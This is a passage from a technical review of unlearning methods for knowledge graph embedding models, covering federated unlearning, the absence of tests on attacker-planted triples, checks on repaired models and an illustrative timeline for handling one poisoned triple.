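where λ measures how strongly the change affects the scores of the triples in the next update, and σ gets smaller the longer that update runs. With σ = 1, a change with λ = 9 keeps only 10% of its effect, but one with λ = 0.1 keeps 91%. KAU took 13.4 seconds on CoDEx-L, compared with 72.8 for GraphDPO and 240.4 for retraining.

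Sparse graphs are harder to repair. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the first round of GraphDPO on WN18RR, a sparse graph, left an MRR of 0.367 on the deleted triples and only 0.323 on the remaining ones. The study also tested MetaEU, the method from *Learn to Unlearn* (2024), which first trains on many small deletion tasks. Its MRR on the remaining triples was even lower, at 0.211.

### Unlearning with several owners

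In federated training, an unlearning method also has to remove the deleted triples' effect from the shared model. FedLU, by Zhu and colleagues, first trains a client's model to treat the deleted triples as false and score them like made-up ones. It then trains on the remaining triples, with the client's model and the shared model learning from each other.

The researchers deleted a random 1% of each client's triples and ran ten passes of unlearning. For RotatE, the share of deleted triples that the clients' models ranked first fell from 64.5% to 19.7%, while the share of test triples ranked first hardly changed, from 26.8% to 26.7%. Models retrained without the deleted triples still ranked 25.2% of them first, so FedLU suppressed some facts that the models would otherwise have inferred. This does harm only when the tracing has picked a true triple for deletion.

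*Federated Knowledge Graph Unlearning via Diffusion Model* (2024) proposes another method, FedDM, which uses a diffusion model, a type of model that generates data by removing noise. FedLU relies on the client that owns the bad triples to identify them. A malicious client would not do this, and the server cannot see the client's triples, so the server would have to exclude that client and retrain with the others.

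### No tests on crafted poison

Nobody seems to have tested an unlearning method for KGE models on triples chosen by an attacker. Xiao et al., Fazel et al., and Zhu et al. all deleted random triples, most of them presumably true.

The deletions were also much larger than a typical targeted attack, which may plant one triple or a hundred. Fazel and colleagues removed 27,211 triples involving 11,412 of the 14,541 entities in FB15k-237. True facts tend to have support elsewhere in the graph, which helps the model predict them again after deletion. An isolated false triple has less support and might be easier to remove permanently. If the attacker planted several false triples that support each other and the tracing missed one, continued training could bring the false answer back.

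### Checking the repair

Studies of unlearning mostly check how highly the model still ranks the deleted triple, but a defender needs to know whether the model still gives the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose a repair moves Ana's embedding from (4, 0) to (3, 0). The model now ranks Kyoto seventh as her birthplace, as the clean model does, so the false triple seems to have been removed. But her citizenship query points to (4, 2), which is 1 unit from Italy and 3 from France, so the model still wrongly answers Italy.

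The operator should therefore compare the model's answers to the withheld queries with those of a clean model, check accuracy on other facts, and repeat both checks after the next update. The rankings must include entities added since the original training, because Pons and colleagues found that leaving them out can overstate a continually trained model's accuracy by up to 25%. The operator also has to block the source of the planted triple, or an extraction program may add it again from the same document.

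The best clean model for this comparison is one retrained without the suspect triples, but once the operator has that model, they can deploy it instead of repairing the poisoned one. Unlearning is therefore most useful as a temporary repair while retraining runs, or where retraining takes days.

### One incident from edit to repair

The timeline below follows one planted triple in a graph the size of FB15k-237 with a monthly rebuild. The measured times come from different graphs and computers, so the totals are only illustrative.

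| Step | Delay | Time since the edit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live check scores the edit and lets it through | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | measured: Wikimedia's median |
| The edit waits for the next rebuild | 15 days | 15 days | assumed |
| The model trains on it | 6 h | 15 days 6 h | measured: average reported by Song and colleagues |
| A user notices the wrong answer and reports it | 3 days | 18 days 6 h | assumed |
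| The operator withholds the affected answers | 10 min | 18 days 6 h 10 min | assumed |
| A program ranks the suspect triples | under 1 s | 18 days 6 h 10 min | measured: Bhardwaj and colleagues, WN18RR |
| A reviewer checks 20 suspects at 2 minutes each | 40 min | 18 days 6 h 50 min | assumed |
| The operator deletes the false triple and retrains | 6 h | 18 days 12 h 50 min | measured: as above |
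| The operator checks the repaired model | 30 min | 18 days 13 h 20 min | assumed |

Only 12 hours of this come from published measurements. Replacing the second training run with KAU, which takes 13.4 seconds, would save almost six hours. Users would still see the wrong answer for just over three days, because the operator withholds it before the repair starts. Detecting the error a day sooner would cut that time by a third.

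Fast unlearning would be much more useful for a model that updates after every edit. The false answer appears almost at once instead of after a 15-day wait, and an operator who faces frequent incidents cannot retrain for six hours after each one. However, deleted facts also return in these conditions, because the model keeps training after the repair.
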